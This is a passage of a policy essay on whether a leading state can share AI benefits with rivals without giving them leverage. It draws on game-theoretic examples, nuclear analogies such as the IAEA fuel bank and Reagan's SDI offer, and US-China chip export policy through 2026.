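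Mueller notes that China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy its advances, in which case China would have little reason to attack. He also advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to exaggerate how much AI will add to its own military power. He doubts that the American government could control that message, because AI companies raising money have a strong reason to promise dramatic results.

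## Can the benefits of a technology be shared without the leverage it confers?

Some benefits can be shared without the leverage. A state could pay a rival a share of its AI profits, or sell it medicines that AI helped to design, without much changing who would win a war. Sharing the AI systems themselves is riskier for the giver unless it can switch them off. But if the receiver comes to rely on systems the giver can switch off, the giver gains leverage over it.

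A transfer confers no leverage if it makes the receiver better off and leaves the odds of a later war nearly unchanged. If it does change the odds, the giver must be able to withdraw the added strength before the receiver uses it.

The earlier example of a state that learns from a rival shows how much withdrawal matters. That state held 20 per cent of a disputed territory and had a 25 per cent chance of winning a war, so peace was worth 2 to it and war was worth 1.5. Suppose a transfer raises its chance of winning to 33 per cent and also brings civilian benefits worth 0.5 in total.

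| What the receiver would still have if it went to war | Value of peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| The added strength and the civilian benefits | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| The added strength only | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Sharing a technology turns a satisfied state into a dissatisfied one if the receiver would keep all the benefits after attacking the giver. If an attack would end those benefits, sharing makes peace safer than before, because the receiver now has more to lose by fighting. This works only if the giver sees the attack coming, since a cut-off that takes effect a month into a short war is too late to protect anyone.

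### What is left after a cut-off

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the options into sharing money, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the resources needed to develop them. The table splits these into narrower options, ordered roughly by how much leverage each gives the receiver.

| What the giver shares | What the receiver can do on the day the giver stops |
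|---|---|
| Money or a share of profits | Keep what it has been paid and whatever it bought |
| Finished products | Use those already delivered until they need replacing or updating |
| Structured access | Use the answers, code and designs it already has, but not the model |
| Computing power hosted abroad | Use any model it trained there and downloaded, but not the machines |
| Chips | Run and train models until the chips fail or become outdated |
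| Model weights | Run and modify the model indefinitely on its own chips |
| Research methods | Train new models and teach others to do so |

The order depends on what else the receiver has, since research methods are worth little without chips.

### Money and finished products

Even a transfer of money can shift power. Suppose that military strength is proportional to military spending, that the giver has 6 units of strength and the receiver 2, and that the receiver spends 4 per cent of its income on its forces. Suppose also that a transfer raises the receiver's income by a tenth. If the receiver spends the usual 4 per cent of the transfer on its forces, its chance of winning a war rises only from 25 to 27 per cent. If it spends the whole transfer on them, its military budget grows to three and a half times its original size and its chance of winning rises to 54 per cent.

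Reserving the money for hospitals would not prevent this, because the receiving government could move its own health budget to the army. It could also spend the money on chips or foreign engineers, so the giver has to consider what is for sale.

The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues review, would have AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Alternatively, a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Recipients have some reason to doubt such promises. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this model to attract investment. Governments have a poor record too. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in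 aid.

Dennis and colleagues would start with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health care, farming and public services, which have fewer military uses than a general-purpose model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the United States help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own.

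### Access that the giver controls

Structured access means letting others use a model through a service the owner controls, without giving them the weights. The owner can refuse certain requests, limit how far customers modify the model, and close accounts. But a customer who loses access keeps what the model has already produced, such as weaknesses it found in an opponent's networks or improvements to a weapon. The customer may also have collected enough answers to imitate the model.

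The owner could offer the model without the capabilities that have the most military use. Dennis and colleagues think that removing these capabilities may be hard and may make the model much less valuable to the receiver.

A government can cut off foreign access to a technology very quickly. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The order was an export control that nobody had used to extract a concession, but it showed every foreign customer that such an order could be used that way.

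Users who lose access to a frontier model can fall back on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested one of the strongest, the Chinese model Kimi K3, on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. This is only a rough guide to what users would lose, because the test measures only hacking and the American models ran with their usual safeguards off.

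Governments may lose little by running AI locally for routine work. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services ran on local machines with modest computing power and at modest cost.

Computing power in a foreign data centre is also easy to withdraw because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, the provider can grant, adjust or end cloud access as needed. But a customer with direct use of the hardware can train a model, download the weights and keep them after the contract ends. A provider that offers only ready-made tools gives away less. Cloud companies could classify what their customers run to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

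### Chips, weights and methods

A chip inside the receiver's borders is beyond the giver's physical reach. The giver can refuse to sell replacements, but this takes time to matter, and the receiver can do a good deal with the chips it has in the meantime. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading AI development grows by a factor of two to three and a half a year. If a receiver owned a tenth of the computing power needed for a leading model, and that requirement tripled every year, it would own about a ninetieth of what it needed after two years.

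The United States has nevertheless treated chips as something to bargain with. After the Trump administration dropped President Biden's rule on exporting AI chips, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed keeping the idea of country tiers and using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". It warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from major markets. CNAS favours secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in computing power.

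Like other knowledge, weights and methods stay with the receiver, so they fail the test if they change the odds at all.

### Benefits in return for restraint

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a bargain modelled loosely on the nuclear one. Members would commit to regulating dangerous frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and stopping non-members from undercutting either effort. Countries that expected to gain most from AI would have to contribute to the others. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

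That threat depends on control of the chip supply chain. By O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the chain's value in 2024, and one Taiwanese company made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. He acknowledged that China was trying to build an independent industry and might offer AI aid with fewer conditions. A receiver with a second supplier would have less reason to fear expulsion.

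O'Keefe also warned that badly designed sharing could let a state defect and "still walk away with shared assets" such as chips and weights. Of the benefits he lists, an expelled member would lose subsidised access to models and any computing capacity reserved for it abroad, but would keep its cash and its trained engineers. Poorer members may want the training most, because it would let them develop AI suited to their own needs.

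*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews similar proposals, including one that would certify countries for meeting safety standards. To qualify, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Woodward and Rogoyski write from the perspective of countries that receive the technology. They recommend that small and middle powers negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool capacity with their neighbours, and continue to train specialists.

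### Paying a state not to build

A state can also give a rival ordinary goods in return for the rival not developing a power-shifting technology. William Spaniel, a political scientist, calls such deals "butter for bombs". *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) shows that the rival may have no reason to take the goods and build a bomb anyway, because a bomb costs money to build and the concessions stop if it starts building.

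Suppose states A and B are dividing goods worth 1 per round, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a war cost of 1 for each. A makes the offers. B would win a war with probability 0.3 now and 0.5 if it had a nuclear weapon. To avoid war, A therefore has to offer B only 0.20 a round today, but would have to offer 0.40 once B had the weapon. The extra 0.20 a round, starting next round, is worth 1.8 to B now.

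| Cost of building | B's chance of winning with the weapon | A's offer per round | Why B does not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 per cent | 0.20 | The weapon is not worth its cost |
| 0.9 | 50 per cent | 0.30 | A already pays enough |
| 0.9 | 60 per cent | 0.20 | A would attack first |

In the middle row, B could still build and raise its income from 0.30 to 0.40, but the gain would be worth 0.9, exactly what the weapon costs. A also does better, because it keeps 0.70 a round, worth 7 in total, while a low offer that led B to build would leave it with 6.2. The two states share the money that B saves by not building.

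In the last row the weapon is more useful, and B gets nothing for giving it up. A would rather fight now, for an expected 6, than let B build it and end up with 5.3. B knows this, so it does not start building.

The deal requires B to remain able to build. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, identifies this requirement as one of two main reasons such bargains fail. If B could build only this round, A would go back to offering 0.20 afterwards, so B would build at once and gain 0.9 (1.8 less the cost). Payments in a technology race can unravel for the same reason. Thorough disarmament, which a cautious A might demand, would also remove A's reason to keep paying.

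The other reason is uncertainty about what B can do or has already done. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) notes that the basic model leaves out secret construction. Suppose A could not see B building, and the weapon would give B a 60 per cent chance of winning. If building cost 0.45, A would have to pay B 0.45 a round not to build, and would keep less than the 0.60 a round it could expect from an immediate war. If building cost 1.35, a payment of 0.35 a round would be enough. A would then prefer the deal, and B would get 3.5 in total instead of the 2 it could expect from a war. Spaniel concludes that rising states sometimes gain when nuclear weapons become more expensive for them to build.

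Duck of Minerva counts Libya, South Korea and Australia among the more successful cases. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) cites an American intelligence finding from 1975 that a handful of allies had tried to win concessions from Washington by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons. A government that rewards restraint therefore gives others a reason to acquire a technology so they can win concessions for not using it.

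For AI, the equivalent would be to offer applications or money to a country that agreed not to build frontier models. Spaniel's conditions suggest that the offer would be most likely to work if building such models was expensive and hard to hide, and if the country could probably still build them later. Nobody knows whether all three conditions will hold at once. Better open-weight models, for instance, could make building cheaper and so increase what the country would have to be offered.

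### The receiver's fear of dependence

If the giver can withdraw a benefit, the receiver may prefer not to accept it. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing can turn into coercion. A leading state could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Or it could supply AI on good terms until another country depended on it, then threaten to stop.

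Suppose a foreign AI service would benefit a country by 20 over the life of a contract, compared with using its own weaker model. Once ministries and companies rely on the service, a sudden cut-off would cause 30 in damage, so late in the contract the supplier could demand a concession worth almost 30. The country should refuse the service if it thinks such a demand is more than two-thirds likely.

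But suppose the country could spend 8 on a backup that reduced the damage to 10. Its gain would fall to 12, but it would still come out ahead even if the demand were certain. The supplier would have less leverage but might make a sale it would otherwise have lost.

A backup also weakens the giver's protection against war, since the receiver loses less when the service stops. In the example at the start of this section, a backup that preserved half of the added strength and half of the civilian benefits would make war worth 2.15 to the receiver, while peace would still be worth 2.5. An imperfect backup can therefore leave both sides reasonably safe, if they can judge how good it is.

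Many governments are trying to reduce their dependence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes efforts to build independent AI infrastructure in Brazil and the European Union, and computing infrastructure in Africa. AI companies have responded by selling "sovereignty-as-a-service", which may only replace one form of dependence with another. *Sovereign AI* (2025) argues that sovereignty is a matter of degree, and treats it as a planning problem in which a country such as India weighs control over its AI against openness to foreign technology. Most countries cannot become fully independent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

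The supplier could promise not to exploit its position, but the promise might not last. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a penalty for breaking it that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and that a country's aims can change with its leaders or with its growing power. Similarly, the Quincy Institute thought a proposed revival of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran might last only as long as a Democrat was in the White House.

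### A fuel bank as a guarantor

Nuclear suppliers have tried to reduce the fear of dependence by letting a third party hold a reserve. The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the raw material for reactor fuel, at a plant in Kazakhstan. The reserve has operated since October 2019 and could provide enough fuel to power a large city for three years. Russia and the United States also keep their own reserves. A country that loses its normal supply can therefore keep its reactors running without owning an enrichment plant.

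The IAEA sells from the bank only as a last resort:

- Exceptional circumstances must have interrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant, and the country must be unable to buy fuel elsewhere.
- The country must accept comprehensive inspections, and the agency must have found no diversion of declared material and have no inspection dispute with the country before its board.
- The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
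- It may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel, and may not enrich, reprocess or re-export it without the agency's consent.

A bank of low-enriched uranium comes close to sharing the benefits of enrichment without the leverage when the buyer has no enrichment plant and inspectors can monitor the material. These conditions matter because most of the work needed to reach weapons grade has already been done on low-enriched uranium, so it would considerably help a state with centrifuges get there.

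The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that no country had yet asked the bank for fuel. This may mean that the reserve reassures buyers, or only that the commercial market works well. The bank leaves countries free to build their own fuel plants, so it cannot stop one that wants enrichment for prestige or for a bomb. A country with a dispute before the IAEA's board is ineligible for the fuel, which makes the guarantee less reassuring to a government that expects such a dispute.

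An AI equivalent of a uranium reserve would need data centres in a third country, with a current model and an operator that would keep serving customers if the original supplier stopped. Uranium can be stored for years, but a stored model soon falls behind newer ones, so the reserve would depend on regular updates from the state it was meant to insure against. Most possible guarantors would also need foreign chips. If the guarantor could ignore the supplier's wishes, the supplier would have to trust it to stop serving a customer that was preparing for war.

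### Joint ownership

States could instead develop the technology together, so that no single government could withhold it from the others. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty organisation that would develop advanced AI and distribute the benefits fairly among its members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a Frontier AI Collaborative, a more flexible body that could develop systems or acquire them from companies, and supply them to countries poorly served by the market. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and suggests that development in one institution might be easier to secure than development in many.

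Publishing the weights of a frontier model might be unsafe, unlike publishing physics results, so the MAGIC proposal combines broad international recruitment with security checks and limits on who sees sensitive research. A member whose scientists could not see that research would have to trust the others, much as an ordinary customer does. But scientists who were given access could take the methods home, and the other members could not undo that by voting.

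If one member hosts the machines, it could seize them in a crisis, and the treaty would then have helped to build its arsenal. Splitting the computing power between several countries would reduce this danger, though each would still hold some of the chips. The country with the strongest AI has the least reason to join, since it would give up its lead in return for a vote.

Members of a joint project may also want to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a treaty which preserves too little sovereignty is more likely to be broken. The project would have to settle in advance what a departing member could take. Joining and then leaving would be an easy way to obtain the weights if members could take them, but a member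 that left with nothing would have spent years funding a system that its former partners could switch off.

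## Would offering frontier AI to a rival, or tolerating its spread, avert conflict?

Offering frontier AI to a rival could avert a conflict if the rival were tempted to attack because it expected to fall further behind, and if the leader could withdraw the help when the rival misused it. Letting the technology spread can also calm a rival, but the leader gets no promise in return. At the end of 2026, the United States is tightening China's access to AI chips, while Chinese developers follow some months behind the American frontier without any agreement to share the technology.

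The 1938 Munich agreement is a poor guide to the effects of offering frontier AI to a rival. Germany was the rising state, and gaining the Sudetenland made it rise faster. In an AI race, the leader may be the rising state. If so, sharing AI with its rival would slow the shift in power, much as "compensation" did in the old European balance of power, when states received territory to offset a rival's gains.

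But the leader in AI is not always the state whose overall power is growing. A country that trails in AI may be gaining in manufacturing, and a gift of AI would then add to its rise, as the concessions at Munich added to Germany's. A leader that expects its rivals to catch up is a declining state. Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash for the possibility that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage.

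### Two promises that nobody can enforce

The leader cannot bind itself not to exploit a larger lead. If it shares AI to solve this problem, it takes on some risk that the laggard will use that AI as leverage, because the laggard cannot bind itself either.

In this example, holding everything for ever is again worth 10, a war reduces each side's payoff by 1, and δ = 0.9. The laggard has a 45 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 3.5 to it and 4.5 to the leader. The table applies Powell's test by showing the most that each state could credibly expect if it waited a round, depending on how much the leader shares.

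| What the leader shares | Laggard's chance of winning next round | Laggard's best prospect if it waits (war now: 3.5) | Leader's best prospect if it waits (war now: 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 per cent | 2.8 | 10 |
| Enough to slow the laggard's decline | 40 per cent | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Enough to reverse it | 80 per cent | 9.1 | 3.7 |

The laggard attacks if the leader shares nothing, but both can do better than by fighting if the leader shares enough to keep the laggard's chance at 40 per cent. The leader would never agree to the largest transfer, because it would then be the leader, not the laggard, that had a reason to attack.

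Under the middle option, the leader has to keep making concessions to the laggard. At 10 per cent, a war would be worth nothing to the laggard, so it could demand nothing. At 40 per cent, a war is worth 3 to the laggard, so the leader has to leave it at least 0.3 in every later round. The leader should still share, because it can satisfy the laggard with a total of 3.5 and keep 6.5, compared with the 4.5 it would get from a war.

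This calculation assumes that the laggard can attack with a fair prospect of success and that both states know how much each gift changes the odds. If Fearon is right that secure nuclear forces protect the laggard's vital interests whatever happens in AI, the laggard's position will not collapse, so it has less reason to attack and the leader has less reason to share. Uncertainty about the odds also makes it harder to aim for the middle row. Stafford and Trager's sharing agreement needs similar precision because it works only for certain gaps between the two states.

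### An offer compared with a leak

A leader that offers to share frontier AI can choose what to share first, ask for inspections or limits on military use, and stop sharing if the laggard breaks the agreement. These safeguards protect the leader less when the laggard keeps more after a cut-off. It keeps the least if it had only structured access, and the most if it received weights and research methods.

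Leakage gives the leader none of these options. A laggard that has copied a model owes nothing for it and will not return it, and the leader may not know what was copied.

A leak can nevertheless reduce the motive for war, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. If China plans to copy American advances, as Mueller thinks possible, attacking American laboratories would cut off its own supply of them. Leaks therefore resemble ongoing concessions that would end if China attacked.

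This kind of peace lasts only while the laggard expects the leaks to continue. If a leader tolerated copying for years and then secured its laboratories just as AI began to matter for war, the laggard's prospects would fall suddenly, and it might attack before they fell further. A leader that intends to stop the leaks does better to stop them early, while the laggard still has time to build up its own research.

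Leaks also reach third parties. If the weights of a strong model become public, the developer's country loses part of its lead over every other state, and the second-place laggard loses part of its lead over the states behind it. Fearon thinks the nuclear balance is a lesser concern than the danger that advanced AI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Offering the system to one government, with conditions on who may use it, carries less of this danger than publishing it. Leader and laggard share an interest in limiting the danger, which gives them something to bargain over even if neither trusts the other about anything else.

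### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Reagan made an offer of this kind to the Soviet Union. In March 1983 he announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for stopping ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet leaders worried that a working shield would let the United States strike first and then block any weakened retaliation. Reagan said he wanted to share the technology so that neither side would have to fear the other's shield.

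Reagan repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, where the two discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously when the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or even milking machines. Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

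Even if Reagan was sincere, Gorbachev had good reason to doubt that the United States would share its missile shield. The technology did not yet exist, so a later president would have had to hand it over, perhaps after the Soviet Union had already given up its missiles. That president would have had a strong reason to refuse, because sharing the design would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the American shield. Gorbachev could judge only by how the United States treated Soviet buyers at the time, and Western governments were restricting exports of far less sensitive goods.

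Gorbachev's disbelief did not lead to war. The Soviet Union had a large, secure arsenal, and a working shield was a long way off. In 1987 he stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and that December the two leaders signed one that allowed each side to carry out inspections on the other's territory. The case is therefore good evidence that a rival may not believe an offer to share a decisive technology, but it cannot show whether an offer that the rival did believe would have prevented a war.

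Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defenses because the United States would not share even milking machines. If an American president offered frontier AI to China today, China would have a stronger reason for doubt, since the United States restricts its access to the chips that AI runs on. To be believable, an offer would have to begin with something useful that China could receive at once.

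### Rewards and threats

Mueller describes three ways to prevent a strike on a country's AI development. The country can defend its laboratories or disable the attacker first, it can threaten retaliation, or it can "reassure and reward" the potential attacker. Rewards could work because a government considering an attack compares it with the peace it expects otherwise. Mueller describes Japan's position when it went to war in 1941 as strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel something similar. Offering a better peace might deter a government that expects ruin if it doesn't attack, even if making the attack riskier would not.

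Mueller's options include technology exchange between American and Chinese companies and greater openness about American aims. Even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Beijing if it expected America's allies to restrain Washington. Mueller advises that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. He accepts that sharing technology reduces a rival's suspicion but tends to increase its ability to attack. He considers the approach more promising for other countries than for China in the near term.

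Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on threats instead. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of advanced AI, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, with strikes on its data centres. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They would also tightly secure chips and model weights to keep them from terrorists and other dangerous users.

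Their proposal is attractive because it could protect the laggard without giving it any AI. If the laggard is sure it can stop the leader at the last moment, it has no need to attack early, and the leader, knowing this, has less to gain by rushing.

Both states would have to recognise the last moment when it came. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short essay arguing for a joint programme, says they will probably recognise it only in hindsight. A laggard that shared this view would have to strike well before then to be safe. Mueller adds that the American AI sector is large, partly duplicated and mostly in private hands, so the government could not easily keep it vulnerable to reassure a rival, even if it wanted to.

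Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter sabotage. A laggard with 4 units of strength has a one-in-four chance of beating a leader with 12. If it destroyed 8 of the leader's units and lost 2 of its own in retaliation, its chance would rise to one in three. Mueller warns that a state might accept such an exchange, and that a state is hard to deter with threats if it expects to hide its part in an attack. Root's simplest model also ends in mutual sabotage.

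RAND's researchers nevertheless doubt that AI will cause a large war. Mueller and three coauthors titled a 2025 article "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". He argues in the collection that wars between states are rare, that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks, and that great powers are the easiest to deter from a major war because the harm it would do is so clear. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, including the possibility that one escalates.

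This assessment limits how much a leader should concede for peace. If the leader would lose 3 units of value in leverage by sharing AI and 30 units in an attack, sharing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 10 percentage points. If that chance is 5 per cent to begin with, sharing isn't worthwhile even if it removes the danger completely. An offer that gives up less leverage, such as civilian applications, could still be worth making.

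### Withholding chips or selling them

Defenders of export controls argue that a larger lead makes the United States safer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A rival that never obtains strong AI also cannot use it as leverage, and controls on chips are easier to enforce than controls on ideas because officials can count chips.

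This argument accounts for what the laggard could demand later, but not for what it can do now. Export controls may slow its AI development without weakening its missiles, submarines or hackers. Its expected future strength would then fall while its current strength stayed the same, bringing it closer to the row of the table in which it attacks. The danger is small if Chinese leaders think AI will change the military balance slowly, and much larger if they expect it to give a decisive advantage.

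American companies that want to sell chips argue the opposite. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that shutting American firms out could benefit their Chinese competitors (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A buyer that builds its AI on foreign chips and software also has something to lose in a conflict.

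The United States tried a limited version of this policy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip less advanced than its best. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. Sellers could ship to China at most half the quantity they supplied to American customers, US laboratories had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. The more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

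The Chinese government mostly declined to depend on American chips. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

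On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments. A Chinese company that had relied on the chips would have lost its supply within a year of the policy's start. The episode is weak evidence about whether dependence restrains a rival, because China never became dependent. It is better evidence that a rival will see the danger of dependence and avoid it, as the earlier discussion of benefit-sharing would predict.

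BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, also issued a rule in mid-November to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in other countries. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs.

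The rule can apply to chips a foreign data centre already owns if the operator later starts serving such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for many advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The United States has thus restricted access to foreign data centres, which it could have cut off in a crisis, while still permitting some chip sales that it could not reverse. One reason is that the data centres offered better chips than the H200, and a customer can train a model there and keep the weights. But if the United States wanted to offer China access that it could later revoke, it would first have to undo this rule.

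### How far behind the followers are

A leader deciding what to offer needs to know the size of its lead, and estimates differ. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from about four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

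Part of the difference comes from what each figure covers. Many of the best open models in 2023 and 2024 came from Meta, an American company, so the open-model average does not measure China's position in those years. All three estimates are about a year old. In the simulated network attack of July 2026, China's Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models. That result suggests a gap remained in hacking, but it does not measure the gap in months.

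Uncertainty about the size of the lead could cause two honest governments to disagree considerably about what a concession was worth. If capability doubled every four months, a leader seven months ahead would be about 3.4 times as capable as its rival, and a leader three months ahead about 1.7 times. If each state's chance of winning equalled its share of combined capability, the leader's chance would be 77 per cent in the first case and 63 per cent in the second. These percentages are only an illustration, because AI capability is not military strength. Published test scores add to the uncertainty because they leave out models that a laboratory has trained but not released.

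Some of the followers' progress may come from the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training their models on large numbers of answers from American models without permission. Both companies have a commercial interest in stopping this, and outsiders cannot easily measure how much it contributed. Chinese laboratories have also published methods that others use.

If imitation explains much of the progress, it has a mixed effect on the risk of war. A developer that learns mainly from the answers of another's model stays behind, so the leader has less reason to fear being overtaken. The follower also needs the leader to keep working. But neither government has promised anything in exchange, and when the follower publishes its weights, every other country gets the copied capability too.

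### From Washington to Shenzhen

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it would meet by November. In a speech on 10 November, covered by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries share good practice in testing models before release. He also said that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

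The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. They produced little on AI that either could hold the other to:

- The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the alert channel more cautiously than Bessent did. In its account the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism, and its scope and operation remained unclear.
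- Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.
- Chinese state media reported a broader and vaguer aim. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination so that AI always remains under human control.

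These accounts describe a meeting of leaders but don't mention a separate working session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An alert channel would still be useful. If an AI system accidentally caused a blackout, a government could tell its rival before the rival mistook the accident for sabotage or an attack, which would reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding. The channel would not address a shift in power that both sides fully understand, and Bessent said explicitly that the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition for supremacy.

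The understanding on human control would also be hard to verify. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to keep their access to large markets. Such standards could make it safer to offer civilian AI conditionally, because the giver could see if the receiver put it to military use.

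Trump's public remarks may have made it harder to reassure China. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. If Chinese leaders believed the remark, they would have more reason to fear the American lead, though they may have taken it as a boast.

### Which conditions hold now

*Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes that rival states build AI in one programme under verifiable international oversight, with agreed ways to slow or pause it in a dispute. Neither state would gain a private lead for the other to fear. The essay claims that the economic gains would be similar to those of separate programmes, but offers no evidence for this. The state hosting the machines could also still seize them. The table compares this proposal with the other policies.

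| Policy | When it lowers the risk of conflict | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional offer | The laggard is tempted to attack, believes the benefits will continue, and would lose them by attacking | China has given no public sign of planning an attack, and American chip policy makes an offer hard to believe |
| Tolerating leakage | Copying keeps the laggard satisfied, and the copies do not help dangerous third parties | Chinese models have stayed within reach of the frontier, but many are open to anyone |
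| Threat of sabotage | Each side can recognise a bid for dominance in time and can still stop it | Uncertain, and the two governments have announced no thresholds |
| Export controls | The laggard's later demands matter more than its temptation to strike first | China is behind in chips but has nuclear weapons, and it has threatened countermeasures |
| Chip sales | The buyer comes to rely on them, and the seller keeps supplying | Beijing restricted imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping |
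| Joint programme | Both sides can verify the work, and neither can take it over | The two governments have agreed to talk, not to build anything together |

The case for a large offer of frontier AI is therefore weak at present. The offer would be meant to remove a temptation to attack, but there is little evidence that China feels one, and the offer would give China lasting leverage. The case would be stronger if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American advantage was both near and decisive, but an offer would then be hardest to believe and most likely to be misjudged. Gorbachev's reply suggests that a leader who may want to make such an offer later should build a record of smaller exchanges first.

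Unrestricted leakage is also a poor substitute for an offer, though it may be keeping the gap tolerable. The United States could reduce theft of weights, which transfers the most lasting capability, while leaving China a lawful way to obtain civilian benefits. Closing every route at once would protect the lead better but would make China's future look worse.

Some precautions help whichever view of China is right. Mueller favours measures that let a country's AI industry survive an attack and measures that identify the attacker, because they threaten nobody. A working alert channel would help with identification, since a government that could quickly rule out an accident could more easily recognise an attack.
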